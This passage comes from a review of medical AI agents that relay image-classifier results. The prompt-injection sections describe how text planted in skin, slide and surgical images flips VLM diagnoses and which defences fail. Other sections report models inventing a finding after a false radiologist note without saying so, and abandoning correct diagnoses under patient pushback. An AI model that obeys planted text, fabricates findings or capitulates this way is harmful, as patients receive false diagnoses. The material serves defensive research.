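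Opus 5 looks far safer, but this seems to be largely because it made little use of the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool was right or wrong. It was right in 12 of the 18 cases with false findings, so it can have been right in at most 14 with true findings. In at least 4 cases, then, the tool had the correct answer and Opus 5 either gave a different one or never called the tool. This was a small pilot study with artificial tools, so the rates are rough. But it shows why a developer has to test an agent with both correct and incorrect tool results, since an agent that ignores its tools will pass a test that uses only incorrect results.

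Accepting a bad result can be just as harmful. In *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM 400 photographs of the back of the eye and asked whether each showed glaucoma. Three segmentation tools measured the optic nerve, and their measurements were often wrong. Adding these measurements turned 178 correct answers into wrong ones but also corrected others, so balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) fell only slightly, from 0.636 to 0.627.

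The team then added a separate checker, which compared each measurement with the photo before the answering model could read it. The checker let through most of the correct measurements but only about a fifth of the wrong ones, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.730. On chest X-rays, the tools were more reliable and raised balanced accuracy from 0.676 to 0.821 without any checking. The checker added only another 0.016.

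The same problem appears outside medicine. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) corrupted search results, and agents gave up 56% of the answers they had got right without searching. In *ToolGate* (2026), the wrong outputs were ordinary tool errors, and agents gave up a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (14%).

### Changed values and added findings

An agent can accept a result and still report it incorrectly. It may copy 12 mm as 21 mm, write "left" for "right", or give last year's volume as this year's. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often produced the right intermediate results but then failed to use the one that answered the question. Erdur and colleagues checked every reported value, but their scores don't distinguish the tool's measurement errors from the agent's reporting errors. A developer could tell these errors apart without a medical expert by comparing each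 number and side in the answer with the tool's saved output.

Added findings are harder to check automatically. In the study by Roy and colleagues, Opus 5 first described one patient's diaphragm as having its normal dome shape. After reading a false statement attributed to a radiologist, it reported "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour" and presented this as visible in the image. The models almost never mentioned that they had changed their answers, so a doctor reading the explanation would have had no sign that the finding came from the false statement.

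These statements were also much more persuasive than the tool's output. Opus 5 gave up 10 of 13 correct answers when the false finding came as a sentence from a "radiologist", but only 1 of 13 when it came from the tool. The two conditions differed in both format and named source, so it's unclear which mattered. Either way, the wording and placement of a classifier's result can affect whether an agent uses it, so a developer who changes them should test the agent again.

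### From the classifier's accuracy to the user's

We can calculate how an agent's relay errors affect a classifier's accuracy. Let Se and Sp be the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, a the share of its positive results that the agent relays as negative, and b the share of its negative results that the agent relays as positive.

A patient with the disease can receive a positive answer in two ways. The classifier may detect the disease and the agent relay this correctly, which has a probability of Se(1 − a). Or the classifier may miss the disease and the agent turn the negative result into a positive one, which has a probability of (1 − Se)b. Adding the two gives:

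End-to-end sensitivity = Se(1 − a) + (1 − Se)b

The same reasoning for a patient without the disease gives:

End-to-end specificity = Sp(1 − b) + (1 − Sp)a

If a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and an agent reverses 2% of its positive results and 1% of its negative ones, sensitivity falls to 0.883 and specificity to 0.893. The table applies these figures to 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the disease. Its last column shows the results for an agent that overrules the classifier selectively.

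| | Classifier alone | Agent with random relay errors | Agent that overrules selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.912 |
| Specificity | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.921 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 117 | 88 |
| False alarms | 9,900 | 10,593 | 7,821 |

With random errors, the agent loses 18 of the 900 cases the classifier found and recovers 1 of the 100 it missed. The agent also cancels 198 false alarms but creates 891 new ones, because far more people are healthy than sick.

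The formulas assume independence, so the agent is equally likely to reverse a result whether it is right or wrong, and can't improve the test overall. Tests are commonly summarized by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Random relay errors multiply this figure by 1 − a − b, so here it falls from 0.800 to 0.776.

An agent that has information the classifier lacks, such as the patient's symptoms, may reverse wrong results more often than right ones. The last column shows what happens if the agent still reverses 2% of correct positives and 1% of correct negatives, but also reverses 30% of false positives and 30% of false negatives. Sensitivity and specificity both improve.

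An agent will find it difficult to improve a good classifier by reversing its results, and is more likely to improve a weak one. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 detects nine cases for every one it misses, so the agent raises sensitivity only if it reverses missed cases at more than nine times the rate at which it reverses correct detections. That ratio must exceed 1.5 at a sensitivity of 0.60, and 99 at a sensitivity of 0.99. The same calculation applies to specificity.

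Wang and Vemuri tested how much an agent could gain by choosing when to trust the classifier. The agent's accuracy was 0.481. Always choosing the best available answer for each paper would have raised it to 0.656, but two practical rules for deciding when to use another answer reached only about 0.50.

Real relay errors may also be more common for faint findings. An agent that looks at an X-ray is probably more likely to dismiss a faint pneumothorax with a score of 0.34 than an obvious one with a score of 0.95. Some faint positives are false alarms, so dismissing them could raise specificity, but the true cases it loses would tend to be early or subtle disease. A developer should therefore measure separately how often the agent reverses right results, wrong results, and results with scores near the threshold.

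The 2% and 1% rates are only illustrative, and the closest measurements come from other tasks. The agent in the paper-sorting study changed 0.8% to 2.4% of the classifier's answers, and the CT agent misread 1.6% of its questions.

### Gains over a language model alone

Tools can greatly improve a language model's performance. The agent that Ferber and colleagues tested had a calculator, web search, about 6,800 medical documents, a cancer-mutation database and models for analysing scans. It also had classifiers that predict genetic changes in a tumour from a microscope slide. The researchers wrote 20 simulated patient cases and listed 109 statements that a good treatment plan should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, and the agent supplied 87.2%.

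Four experts also divided the agent's answers into 245 statements and rated 223 as correct, 16 as wrong and 6 as potentially harmful. In two cases where a test result contradicted the patient's file, the agent pointed out the conflict and recommended another genetic test. This is useful, and a classifier alone can't do it. According to the review *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, the study shows technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness.

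Agents benefit similarly from tools that do exact calculations. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* cites work by Goodell and colleagues in which medical calculators cut wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. If the calculators were correct, the agents caused the remaining errors, for example by choosing the wrong calculator or entering the wrong value. The agents were therefore far more accurate than the language models alone, but less accurate than a calculator that someone fills in correctly.

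In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) compared agents against each of their two components on 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The tools were two medical vision-language models rather than dedicated classifiers.

| System | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, the agent's language model, alone | 52.4 |
| MedGemma, a tool, alone | 66.7 |
| Lingshu, a tool, alone | 70.2 |
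| MedRAX-style agent with both tools | 69.6 |
| Agent trained to judge the tools | 73.8 |

The MedRAX-style agent scored 17 points higher than its language model but slightly lower than Lingshu, the better of its tools. A study that compared the agent only with the language model would have reported a large improvement, even though a hospital already using Lingshu would have gained nothing from the agent.

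The trained agent did beat both tools. Huai and colleagues rewarded it for correct final answers, so that it could learn which tool to trust for each kind of question. When the tools disagreed and at least one was right, it chose a correct answer 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the MedRAX-style agent. The trained X-ray agent of Gan and colleagues also beat its best single tool. Together, these results are good evidence that an agent can add accuracy when it has several tools and has learned their weaknesses. But *RadAgent* (2026), which describes a trained agent for chest CT, warns that such an agent may become less effective as its tools change and recommends retraining it after substantial changes.

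Any gain over a language model alone comes partly from having more information. GPT-4 without tools couldn't predict a mutation from a slide, so an agent that passed on most of the classifier's results would have done better even if it misreported some of them. To find out whether a classifier loses accuracy inside an agent, a developer has to run the classifier on the same slides with and without the agent, then compare the classifier's results with the agent's final statements. Ferber and colleagues didn't make this comparison, and 20 cases would have been too few for it, because an agent that misreported 2% of results would have a two-in-three chance of making no such error in 20 attempts.

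## Skin images with planted text: the added attack surface

In the study by Roy and colleagues, one false sentence attributed to a radiologist made Claude Opus 5 abandon most of its correct answers. An attacker could plant such text. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction or as evidence. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a way to add text to its input.

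### Three chatbots and 52 skin lesions

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, gave three VLMs 52 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half of them invasive melanomas and half harmless moles. Laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. In April 2026, the team used the public chat websites to ask each model to label each lesion benign or malignant.

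Each photograph came in four versions. One was unaltered, and the other three had a word that contradicted the true diagnosis, placed in the picture, in the metadata (the descriptive data stored with the file), or in both. The team ran every version three times, which gave 156 answers per model and version. All figures in the table are percentages, and sensitivity and specificity use the majority answer of the three runs.

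| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unaltered | 62.2 | 59.0 | 58.3 |
| Sensitivity, unaltered | 61.5 | 15.4 | 38.5 |
| Specificity, unaltered | 65.4 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Accuracy, text in picture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Accuracy, text in metadata | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy, text in both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The models performed poorly even without an attack. Gemini called almost everything benign and missed 22 of the 26 melanomas. Many of the moles were atypical, which made the test hard, but *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* reports a similar accuracy of 61% for GPT-5 on 100 images.

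With the planted text, only 4 of 1,404 answers were correct, and the differences between the models almost disappeared. The attack worked in both directions. Claude, for example, changed its answer from benign to malignant for 17 moles and from malignant to benign for 16 melanomas.

The rest of the output barely changed. Güler and colleagues also asked for seven other details, including the patient's sex and the lesion's size and place on the body. Average accuracy was 45.9% for unaltered images and 44.3% for altered ones. Only the size estimates got measurably worse, falling from 60.5% to 53.2%. A doctor would therefore receive the opposite diagnosis with a description about as plausible as usual.

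Two common warning signs, low stated confidence and inconsistent answers, also failed to flag the altered images. On those images, average stated confidence rose slightly for Claude and Gemini and by 6 points for GPT-5.4. The models contradicted themselves across the three rounds in at most 2% of cases, compared with 15% to 25% on unaltered images. A developer who repeats a question to turn a one-word answer into a score would therefore get the most consistent scores when the answers were wrong.

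Güler and colleagues call this a worst case, because their attacker knew every diagnosis. Someone who only wanted to hide melanomas wouldn't need the diagnoses, because they could mark every image as harmless. If the models followed the text as closely as they did here, they would miss nearly every melanoma. Accuracy on these 52 images would still be about 50%, because the moles would be labelled correctly, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy might notice little change.

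### Text as an instruction and as evidence

An ordinary program keeps its commands separate from its data. A VLM receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the picture as one sequence of numbers, with no reliable barrier between instructions to follow and content to analyze. If the image encoder captures text in the picture, that text can influence the answer much as typed words do. Metadata can have the same effect if the software passes it to the model, but Güler and colleagues couldn't determine how the chat websites handled it.

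Planted text can tell the model what to report, or it can assert a diagnosis. The text in the skin images gave no command, so it probably acted as evidence. Labels in pictures are usually right, so relying on them would usually have helped a model trained on labelled pictures.

VLMs also give text a lot of weight without an attack. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues found that text dominated decisions about chest X-rays even when the image contained the evidence. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues replaced X-rays with ones showing the opposite finding. Four systems that did use the image still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

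The earlier oncology study, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025), used planted text that directly told the model to overlook the cancer. It tested images from 18 patients with visible cancers, including CT scans, ultrasound images and photographs of melanomas. With this text, the share of lesions missed rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Text that a person could easily overlook still worked, though low contrast made it less effective on the Claude models.

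The 2026 models did worse under attack than these 2024 models, but that doesn't show that newer models are more vulnerable, because the images differed in difficulty. Clusmann and colleagues used images of obvious cancers, while the skin lesions were hard to classify, and a model may rely more on text when it has little visual evidence.

A study of surgical video fits this explanation. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs on 100 short clips. When false text stayed on screen throughout a clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and Qwen 2.5-VL's from 70% to 16%. On clips with clearly visible bleeding, Gemini was always right without the false text and still right 77% of the time with it.

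The planted text also changed how the models described the scene. When the researchers asked about the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before the verdict, GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%. They conclude that the attack disrupts perception. But the models may have perceived the blood and written a description to match the text, and we can't tell which from their written answers. Either way, a doctor can't rely on the explanation to expose a false verdict.

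### Labels that nobody meant as an attack

Pathologists often write on glass slides, for example to record how many lymph nodes contain cancer. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues checked slides at five German institutions and found pen marks on 18.1% of them. Two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

The team then tested Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on slides with no label, a correct label or a false one. The models had to judge a tumour's stage, count affected lymph nodes and identify a mutation. They were right 84% to 100% of the time with correct labels and never with false ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified the mutation in 93% of unlabelled cases, so false labels misled it even on a task it could do well from the image alone.

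Even a logo could mislead the models. The researchers made up logos for two fictional centres, one for prostate cancer and one for ovarian cancer, and put them on slides of both cancers. GPT-4o named the right cancer 18% of the time without a logo, 100% with the matching logo and 0% with the other centre's logo.

Correct labels create a problem for validation. If the test slides carry the pathologist's notes, a VLM can score close to 100% by copying them and then fail on new slides. Takeda and Sakai found that some models grouped ultrasound scans by the doctors' notes, which suggests the same risk. Güler and colleagues list other everyday sources of text, such as screenshots of teaching cases, labels added during export from hospital systems, and file names copied from earlier reports.

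### Ink, scale bars and altered pixels

Dedicated classifiers have a similar weakness. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma classifier approved for the European market. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 moles with and without marks from a surgical skin pen. The marks raised false alarms from 17 to 58, so specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, while sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%. Cropping the photographs to remove the ink reduced false alarms to 3 and kept sensitivity at 100%.

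Scale bars, the printed rulers that show a lesion's size, can be worse. *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested six designs on a market-approved melanoma classifier. Four cut its specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9%, so with the worst design it flagged every mole. Sensitivity did not change significantly.

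Both kinds of mark mostly caused false alarms, perhaps because doctors had marked more of the melanomas than the moles in the training images. The type of error a VLM makes depends on what the planted text means, so an attacker can choose between causing a false alarm and causing a missed melanoma, which is usually more dangerous.

Attackers can also make a classifier miss disease, but this takes more skill. Software can calculate small pixel changes that push an image across the classifier's threshold but leave it looking almost the same to a person. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* describes a breast tissue classifier whose accuracy fell from 98.90% to 10.99% under such an attack. Similar attacks on skin cancer classifiers have cut performance by up to 75%, according to *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*.

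In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) trained image generators to alter the anatomy in mammograms, adding cancerous tissue to normal images or removing it from cancerous ones. The altered images reversed the classifier's result in 251 of the 363 cases it had first classified correctly, including 42 of 44 cancers. Five radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. In a sense, the classifier's output was correct for many of these images, because the visible signs of cancer were gone, and a VLM or a human reader would face the same problem.

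### What an attacker needs

All of these attacks require a way to supply or alter a file. The table shows what else each one needs.

| Attack | Further requirements | Systems at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text | None | Any language model that receives the text |
| Calculated pixel changes | A copy of the model or a similar one, and technical skill | Classifiers and VLMs |
| Added or erased tissue | Many real scans and a trained image generator | Classifiers, VLMs and human readers |

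Pixel attacks can do much more damage when the attacker has full access to the model. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* cites a test on lung scans in which an attack with full access reduced accuracy by 36%, while a simple attack without it reduced accuracy by 2–3%. But an attacker can sometimes develop the pixel changes on a public model and use them against a private one. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes this risk for models that many pathology tools build on, and *When Background Matters* (2026) does so for medical VLMs. A VLM is therefore exposed to pixel attacks as well as planted text.

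Many people handle a medical file before a model receives it. In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues point out that scans often reach a hospital from outside practices on discs or shared servers, and that malicious software in a web browser could change what the user sends. Patients who use a chatbot supply the file themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that there is little evidence about how often such attacks happen.

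### Exposure in the four arrangements

No study has compared the four arrangements under the same attack, but their designs suggest large differences.

An input collector that processes only the patient's own words has little exposure to planted text. If it also extracts values from uploaded letters or records, text planted in them could change a value before the fixed algorithm receives it. The algorithm's limits, such as a maximum dose, would still apply.

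A result explainer can be almost as safe as the classifier if the language model receives only the classifier's result. Text in the image can then affect the explanation only by changing the classifier's score, as ink does. If the developer also gives the language model the image or the patient's notes so that it can answer questions, planted text could make the model contradict the result. The hospital can detect this by comparing the explanation with the stored result.

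A tool-calling agent gives planted text the most ways to enter, because it may receive images, notes, web pages and the output of other tools. CXReasonAgent removes one of these routes by keeping the image from the language model. Planted text could also stop an agent from calling the classifier, which would leave no stored result to check.

Having several agents discuss a case doesn't reliably protect against planted text. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) tested this with written medical cases. With the language model Llama, the attack changed 60.9% of one multi-agent system's correct answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 52.2% for a single model. With Qwen, the figures were 26.8% for the multi-agent system and 28.7% for the single model. All the agents received the same planted text, so most of them could make the same mistake and outvote the rest.

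The exposure is simplest when the new model replaces the classifier. The same model processes the planted text and makes the diagnosis, and there is no separate classifier result to compare it with.

### Defences and what they cost

Warnings in the prompt have mostly failed on images. In the pen-mark study, accuracy with misleading labels and logos was still 6.5% or less when the prompt included an instruction to ignore labels and look only at the tissue. In the oncology study, Clusmann and colleagues tried a reminder to behave ethically, a second model as supervisor, and both together. The reminder cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 27.8%, but none of the three methods worked for the other models. In the bleeding test, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered GPT-o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

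Sakib and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, though only on text. They tested seven existing defences and their own against eight attacks, two that use instructions and six that use persuasion. The table shows results for MDAgents, one of the multi-agent systems, running on Llama. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to the one the attacker wants.

| Defence | Successful attacks (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
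|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| Warning in the prompt | 61.1 | 78.8 |
| Markers around the patient record | 62.0 | 80.2 |
| Task repeated after the record | 55.5 | 78.2 |
| Model trained to resist injection | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| DataSentinel, a detector | 37.0 | 81.4 |
| PromptGuard 2, a detector | 36.3 | 81.4 |
| PromptArmor, which removes suspicious text | 23.9 | 80.4 |
| Check against the patient's findings | 7.4 | 81.2 |

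The two detectors have a drawback that the table doesn't show, which is that a flagged record gets no answer. The existing defences mainly look for instructions, and they often missed text written like a normal clinical opinion. One such note, which presented the wrong treatment as expert consensus, still succeeded in 44% of cases against the best defence.

The last row shows the team's own method. A language model first separates the patient's findings, such as test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and advice. If any judgment supports the system's answer, another model checks all the judgments against the findings alone. The software deletes the judgments that fail this check, and the system answers again. This costs about $2 per 1,000 records.

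The defence also deletes some good advice. On the standard exam questions, a correct expert note raised the accuracy of MDAgents with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but with both the note and the defence, accuracy was 93%. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 37% without a note, 83% with a correct one, and 52% with the note and the defence. An attacker who could rewrite the text after each answer still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases. The defence treats the recorded findings as correct, so it can't catch a falsified laboratory value.

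Classifier defences have drawbacks too. Training on deliberately altered images is among the most effective, but *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* reports that it lowers accuracy on normal images. In the breast tissue study, which used a milder version that added random noise to the training images, accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 98.08%.

For skin images, Güler and colleagues recommend removing metadata, detecting text in the picture, confirming where the file came from and having a dermatologist review every result. They tested none of these measures. Removing metadata should be easy and would close one of the two routes they used. Removing text from the picture is harder, because the software could miss some of it or erase something useful, such as the marker that shows which side of the body is in the scan.

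## What patients and clinicians do with a result delivered in conversation

Even a correct classifier result helps only if a person understands it and acts on it. A language interface could make that more likely by explaining the result and the next step. It could also bury the result among other suggestions, or change what it says about the result when the person objects.

### Diabetes advice built on a retinal classifier

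Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. *Integrated image-based deep learning and language models for primary diabetes care* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepDR-LLM, a system that helps primary care doctors detect the condition and advise patients. A dedicated classifier grades photographs of the retina, and software turns the grade into a fixed phrase such as "DR grade: 0 (DR not present)". A language model then drafts advice from this phrase and the patient's history and test results. In the clinical study, doctors edited the draft and gave the advice in person, so patients never chatted with the model.

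The team tested the parts separately and then together.

| Outcome | Doctors alone | Comparison | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at spotting retinopathy that needs referral | 81.0% | 92.3% (doctors with the classifier) | Classifier |
| Advice in Chinese with nothing inappropriate | 54% | 77% (language model alone) | Language model |
| Advice in English with nothing inappropriate | 71% | 71% (language model alone) | No difference |
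| Referred patients who saw an eye specialist within two weeks | 58.4% | 77.8% (doctors with both) | Unclear |

Language played no part in the gain in image reading. Without help, the least sensitive city doctor found 37% of the eyes that needed referral on standard photographs. When the doctors graded the same photographs a week later with the classifier's help, the lowest figure was 78%. Memory may explain a little of the improvement.

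The advice test is the best evidence in favor of the language model, although it involved only one primary care doctor in each language. Specialists rated the risk of harm as low for 88% of the model's Chinese recommendations and 60% of the doctor's. In English the figures were 57% and 55%, both worryingly low. The model was given the correct retinopathy grades in this test. In a further comparison, its advice was of similar quality when it was given the classifier's grades instead, and significantly worse when it was given no grades.

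The referral result matters most to patients and is the hardest to interpret. Doctors at a Shanghai health centre worked without the system for six weeks and with it for the next six. They saw 154 patients with retinopathy that needed referral in the first period and 144 in the second. Those in the second period saw the eye specialist after a median of 4 days, compared with 7 in the first. Patients with newly diagnosed diabetes reported eating better and taking their medication more reliably.

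However, the study wasn't randomized, and doctors got the classifier and the language model on the same day. Clearer advice may have persuaded more patients to go, but doctors may also have sounded more certain because they had the classifier's support. A third group of doctors with only the classifier would have separated the two effects. Like the Stanford insulin trial, the study compared a combined system with usual care.

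Li and colleagues also asked three specialists and 372 patients to compare the doctor's original advice, the model's draft and the doctor's edited version. Specialists ranked the edited version first in 56% of cases, and patients did so in 64%. The edited version had the advantage of being a second draft, but the result still supports giving a language model's text to a doctor before it reaches the patient.

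### Members of the public using a chatbot

Results were much worse when people used a language model without a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

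This study shows how much information a conversation can lose, although it did not involve a classifier. The table gives, for each stage, the percentage of cases in which at least one relevant condition appeared.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model's side of the conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
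| User's final answer | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 | Under 34.5 |

People in the control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Some of the loss occurred because users left out relevant information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message was incomplete. Users supplied more symptoms later in 7 of those 16. A doctor would normally ask for the missing facts, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

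Users also missed some correct conditions that the models had mentioned. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

A validated image classifier would avoid the first loss because it doesn't depend on the patient's description, but the second could still happen. A chatbot that reports "the scan shows a pneumothorax" and then discusses four other causes of chest pain gives the patient the same kind of choice that these participants handled badly.

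Doctors can have trouble using AI too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which AI did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays, and another in which language models only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors who used it. The retinal classifier may have helped more because some of the doctors using it were missing most cases of the disease.

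The participants weren't ill, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but high scores on tests without real users won't show whether they do, even if the tests include simulated patients. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing the patient, 60.7% of the simulated users identified a relevant condition, and the simulated users' scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

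### Asking a classifier to explain itself

People might use a classifier's result more sensibly if they could ask how the classifier reached it. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 people who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that show what influenced a model's prediction. For each of ten applications, participants made a decision, saw a classifier's prediction, and could then change their answer. The classifier was right 70% of the time.

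One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, such as which facts affected the prediction most and what change would have reversed it. Two groups got the same explanations through a chat with preset buttons, and one of these chats also checked the participant's own reasons. For the last group, GPT-4 ran the explanation tools and answered typed questions.

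| Interface | Kept a right answer when the classifier was wrong (%) | Corrected a wrong answer when the classifier was right (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 57 | 35 | 62 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29 | 50 | 65 | 34 |
| Button chat | 23 | 60 | 67 | 52 |
| Button chat that checked reasons | 26 | 52 | 64 | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 11 | 48 | 63 | 62 |

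Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer when the classifier was wrong, and this over-reliance was greatest in the GPT-4 group. That group was significantly worse than the dashboard group at resisting bad advice and no better at accepting good advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group would have done better by always following the classifier.

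That last point could be an argument for persuasive explanations, since more agreement with a classifier that is better than its users should raise accuracy on average. But many medical classifiers are cleared on the understanding that a clinician also examines the case, and that protection depends on the clinician rejecting the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on cases that its user had first judged correctly. At the rates in this experiment, the user would keep the correct judgment in 57 of those cases after seeing only the prediction, and in 11 after a conversation with GPT-4.

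The conversation didn't improve understanding either. The researchers asked participants for the three facts that mattered most to their decisions and compared them with the facts that had most influenced the classifier. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the classifier's ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. People with the dashboard or the button chats found the system more understandable and predictable than people with no explanations. But the button chats had no significant advantage over the dashboard, even though the paper's abstract reports better understanding and higher trust for them.

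He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which a fluent explanation makes people feel they understand a system better than they do. This fits the results, though the experiment didn't test it directly. The team added the GPT-4 group after registering their study plan, so that comparison is more exploratory. Radiologists may be harder to sway about a scan than lay people are about a loan. Patients asking about their own scans probably have even less basis for judging the answers than these participants did.

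### When the user disagrees

A language model can change how it describes a result if the user objects, whereas a dashboard shows the same description every time. The tendency to agree with users against the evidence is called sycophancy.

Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 written medical cases. After each model gave its diagnosis, a simulated patient disputed it three times without adding any medical facts. In most conversations the patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis: a close alternative, an unrelated disease or a disease the researchers had made up. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time and switched to a third diagnosis another 19.5% of the time.

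| Model | Changed its diagnosis when the patient proposed a close alternative (%) | Adopted a made-up disease (%) | Accuracy lost on exam cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5 | 0 | About 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5 | 2.8 | About 12 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3 | 26.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 31.9 |

The last column is the best guide to harm. Many of the cases were so difficult that the first diagnosis was often wrong, and giving up a wrong diagnosis does no harm. The accuracy figures are for easier cases from medical licensing exams, in which the patient believes a close alternative diagnosis. MedGemma is a version of Gemma with medical training, which seems to have made it considerably less likely to give up a diagnosis.

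When patients expressed mild doubt without suggesting another diagnosis, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. The most effective patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had always dismissed, and the leading diagnosis changed in 85.7% of those conversations. High confidence gave limited protection. In conversations where the model had given its diagnosis the top confidence rating and the patient only expressed doubt, MedGemma still abandoned the diagnosis 26.7% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 93.5% of the time.

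Pushback from a user can also make a model abandon a correct answer about an image it was given. Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, asked four small open vision-language models yes-or-no questions about medical images. When a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user also offered a fake prescription as support. The models reversed 80.1% of their correct answers. Across all the tests, about two-thirds of the reversals came after the first objection.

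The fake prescription had opposite effects on two models from the same family. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reversals from 45.9% to 89.6% with one script and lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 77.7% to 50.9% with another. The drop may have occurred because the suspicious document prompted the model to recheck the image. The models' explanations also did not reliably match their answers. One reply from Qwen3-VL-8B included the statement that the prescription could not override a scan that clearly showed both kidneys, but the model still changed its answer to "No".

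Other tests give much lower rates. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports sycophancy in 6.99% of responses in longer medical conversations and 2.53% in single exchanges. The rate in longer conversations ranged from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that a developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing the model carefully. The studies used different models, forms of pressure and definitions, so no single rate applies to all medical chatbots.

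Answers can also get worse when the user isn't arguing. For *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected 2,437 exchanges between patients and physicians from an online forum and gave the patients' questions, in order, to five models. By the third question, the rate of wrong answers had roughly tripled. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100. Some of this may be because follow-up questions are harder. But nearly a third of Claude Haiku's conversations included both a fully correct and a completely wrong answer.

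A model's advice can change when a user adds details or words the description differently. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Two other users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

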